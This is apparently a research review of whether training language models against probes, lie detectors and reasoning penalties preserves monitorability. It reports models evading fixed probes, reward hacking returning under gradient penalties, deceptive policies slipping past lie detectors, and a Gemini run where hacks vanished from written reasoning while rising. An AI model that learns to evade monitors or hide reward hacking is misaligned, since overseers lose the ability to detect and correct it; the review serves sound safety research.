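This is good evidence that training against a probe needn't erase a concept from the network, but weaker evidence that an auditor could catch a dishonest model. A bomb-making tutorial is obviously harmful from its text, so a network that can process the text's meaning is likely to represent the harm somewhere. An auditor cares more about what the text doesn't show. On MASK itself, where the lies are less obvious, new probes scored only 0.73 on the original Qwen model and 0.69–0.72 on the trained ones. In one of the study's own illustrations,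 a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe. Libon and colleagues take this as proof that the concept is still detectable, but an auditor might call it a false alarm.

### Keeping the old probe or fitting a new one

Whether a model can be trained "without losing monitorability", the phrase in the September study's title, depends on the type of monitor. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring: reusing the original probe, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear probe there, reading another layer, and having a different model read the text. When they repeated the harmlessness task with gradients passing through the probe, the first two levels gave very different results.

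| Probe | AUROC for harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Original probe, with no harmfulness training | 0.87 |
| Original probe, after 50 updates | 0.58–0.64 |
| New linear probe, after 50 updates | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe failed both when the probe used in training stayed fixed and when it was refitted. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 across the layers.

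When training used the same probe's score as a plain number, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84–0.86. To isolate the gradient's effect, Fel and colleagues took a method that scored the output with a frozen copy and added a gradient through a probe on the policy's own hidden states. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. These harmfulness experiments used one random seed per setting, but the pattern matches the file-reading experiment, which used three. In that experiment, too, the old probe failed but a new one worked, reaching an accuracy of 0.97–0.98.

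These numbers are less reassuring because fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, which are easy to collect for harmful text but harder to collect for a model secretly pursuing its own goal. A developer who could reliably label examples of secret goal pursuit would have little need for the probe.

Fel and colleagues also found conditions under which Nanda's worry comes true. They trained a very small network and repeatedly located and deleted the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When they did this every 20 or more updates, the network rebuilt a version that a linear probe could read. When they did it every 10 or fewer updates, a linear probe could read almost nothing, but a small nonlinear network could still recover the feature almost perfectly. The network had learned to store the feature as a product with other features and still used it. Deleting a direction is harsher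 than penalizing a probe's score, and this was one run of a toy model. In the language models, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02–0.04, and the gap was about as large without any harmfulness training, so there was little sign of this kind of re-encoding.

### Training with a map of hidden-state dynamics

A detector might hold up better if it followed how a model's reasoning develops instead of reading one token at a time. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, tested a learned map of this kind, which they call Representational Effective Theory (RET). An encoder $f$ compresses the hidden states up to token $t$ into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and a second network $g$ learns to predict the next list from the current one:

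$$z_t = f(h_1,\dots,h_t), \qquad g(z_t) \approx z_{t+1}$$

The first number in the list is also trained on labels to indicate reward hacking. Passing it through $\sigma$ gives a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their detector, RET, before the model had learned to cheat. They used another language model to write examples of programmers who exploited a flawed test system, considered exploiting it but decided not to, or never thought of it. They then trained RET on the hidden states that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B produced when processing these texts. Without training RET further, they tested it on a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. RET flagged all 278 cheating responses and 14 of the 275 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about cheating.

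Next, they repeated the reinforcement learning from the original model with the frozen detector in the reward. If $F$ is the points for correct formatting, from 0 to 1, each token received

$$r_t = F + \begin{cases} -4 & \text{if } s_t > 0.5 \\ +4 & \text{if } s_t \le 0.5 \text{, the tests pass and the response isn't flagged} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The detector flags a response if at least 20 of its tokens score above 0.7. Every token in a perfectly formatted honest solution with no suspicious tokens receives a reward of 5. If a response passes by cheating and 40 of its tokens score 0.8, those tokens each receive −3 and the others receive at most 1.

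With this reward, cheating stayed near zero for all three random seeds over 720 updates, twice as many as had produced the cheating model. The trained models also solved more new problems without cheating than models trained without the detector. An ordinary linear probe did about as well, so the results don't show that the map makes a better reward.

They also compared this with adding the detector's score directly to the training loss, so that gradients passed through it. Cheating eventually returned in every run that used a linear probe, a difference-of-means score or the main version of RET. With a variant of RET, cheating did not return in two of three runs.

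Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked the detectors after training by having the trained models read the same 553 labelled responses. After training with the score as a plain number, RET and the linear probe still flagged nearly all the cheating. After training with gradients, none of the detectors flagged any responses, yet RET's AUROC for individual tokens was still above 0.99. AUROC can stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores. If cheating tokens drop from 0.9 to 0.3 and honest ones from 0.1 to 0.01, the order is still perfect, but a threshold of 0.7 flags nothing. A developer could repair such a detector by lowering the threshold, but would first have to notice that it had failed.

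These results are more encouraging than those of Wong, Engels and Nanda, where the penalty was also a plain number but the policy still ended up cheating in most runs. One likely reason is that RET and the linear probe were trained on examples of the same exploits the policy could use, whereas the earlier probe was trained on deception in general. Detectors trained for a known kind of cheating may be much less effective against a kind that nobody expected.

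### When lie detectors produce honesty

Lie detectors can also be used earlier, when people label the training data. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. A detector flagged suspected lies for simulated human labellers. The labellers preferred the lie 73% of the time when the detector missed it, but preferred the truth 88% of the time when the detector caught the lie. Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama 3 models on these preferences.

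If the detector catches a share $p$ of the lies, a lie beats the truth with probability

$$0.73(1-p) + 0.12p$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is about 43%, so honesty is the better strategy on average. But if the policy finds a kind of lie that the detector catches only 10% of the time, that lie wins 67% of the time.

With GRPO, which lets the policy try new answers, some trained policies evaded the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest policies when the detector caught enough lies or when a strong enough penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. A policy that doesn't try new answers during training has less chance to discover lies that the detector misses, which may explain DPO's result.

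Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with a 405-billion-parameter one, which is still high. If the 14% is a share of all answers, the detector caught less than 99% of the trained model's lies, because missing only 1% of them would have left at most 1% of answers deceptive and undetected. The method was also sensitive to differences between the text the detector learned from and the text used to train the model.

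### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google shows how a penalty can hide a behaviour without reducing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, and gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write there. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Figures for the run are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

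| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words associated with reward hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a similar run in which the reward couldn't depend on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk.

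Written reasoning is only an analogy for hidden states. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still do the same thing, often with little loss in performance. It can't simply leave out a hidden state, because later layers compute the answer from it. Changing how the network stores a concept may require changing everything that uses it. Researchers can also fit a new probe after hidden states have shifted, as Libon and colleagues did, but nobody can recover a sentence the model never wrote. However, people can read written reasoning without labelled examples, so losing it may do more harm than losing a probe.

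### Using a detector without penalizing its score

Some alternatives keep the detector's score out of the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes to find tasks that encourage cheating, such as ones that are impossible to solve honestly. Developers could pause the run and fix those tasks before continuing. The policy then gets no reward for avoiding the probe. Some pressure to avoid it remains, though, if developers keep changing the training until the probe stops flagging cheating.

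A detector can also be used to correct the finished model as it writes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted the cheating model's hidden states whenever RET's score went above 0.5, without changing the model's weights. On 64 programming problems, detected cheating fell from 37.5% to zero. The model kept all 12 of its honest solutions and gained two more, although more responses ended without an answer. A separate check found that some solutions at stronger settings still returned memorised test outputs, which the main measure of cheating had missed.

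Another approach is to penalize a decision's dependence on a concept while letting the model keep the concept. A model that screens job applications may need to understand that an applicant is a woman, but its score shouldn't depend on that. Fel and colleagues tried this on OLMo-3-7B, which becomes more sycophantic during preference training even though fewer than 1% of the training examples look sycophantic. They penalized the effect of a sycophancy direction on the model's preference between two answers. Sycophancy stayed near its level before preference training, and the model kept most of what it gained from the training. The original detector's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. Removing suspicious examples from the data had reduced sycophancy much less effectively.

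### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Both sides accept that a policy can evade a fixed probe, and that a new probe can sometimes recover what the old one missed. To make progress on their remaining disagreements, they would first have to agree on which detector must still work after training. A developer who plans to run an existing detector on the finished model needs to know how often it catches bad behaviour and how often it gives false alarms at its original threshold, which a new probe's AUROC doesn't measure.

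The test should also use the trained model's own answers. Libon, Fel and Ustaomeroglu and their colleagues mostly had trained models read text that the models hadn't written. This shows whether a model still represents cheating when it reads about it, but the model may have learned to cheat in ways that those texts don't contain. Testing on the model's own answers takes a lot of labelling if training has worked, because few of the answers are bad. If only 1% are bad, finding 100 bad answers means checking about 10,000.

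Ordinary training also changes hidden states, so the run should be compared with one of the same length without the detector. Both runs should continue well past the point where behaviour first improves. RET's direct penalty kept cheating low for about 300 updates before it failed, so it would have looked successful in a shorter experiment.

McGrath's proposal needs its own test. Researchers could deliberately give some models a hidden bad habit, leave others without one, and train all of them against one kind of tool. Auditors would then examine the models with a different kind of tool, without knowing which had the habit. If the auditors did as well as they do on models never trained against a detector, Mowshowitz's rule would look too strict. If they missed habits that were still there, the rule would look justified, even if the original probe had scored well.
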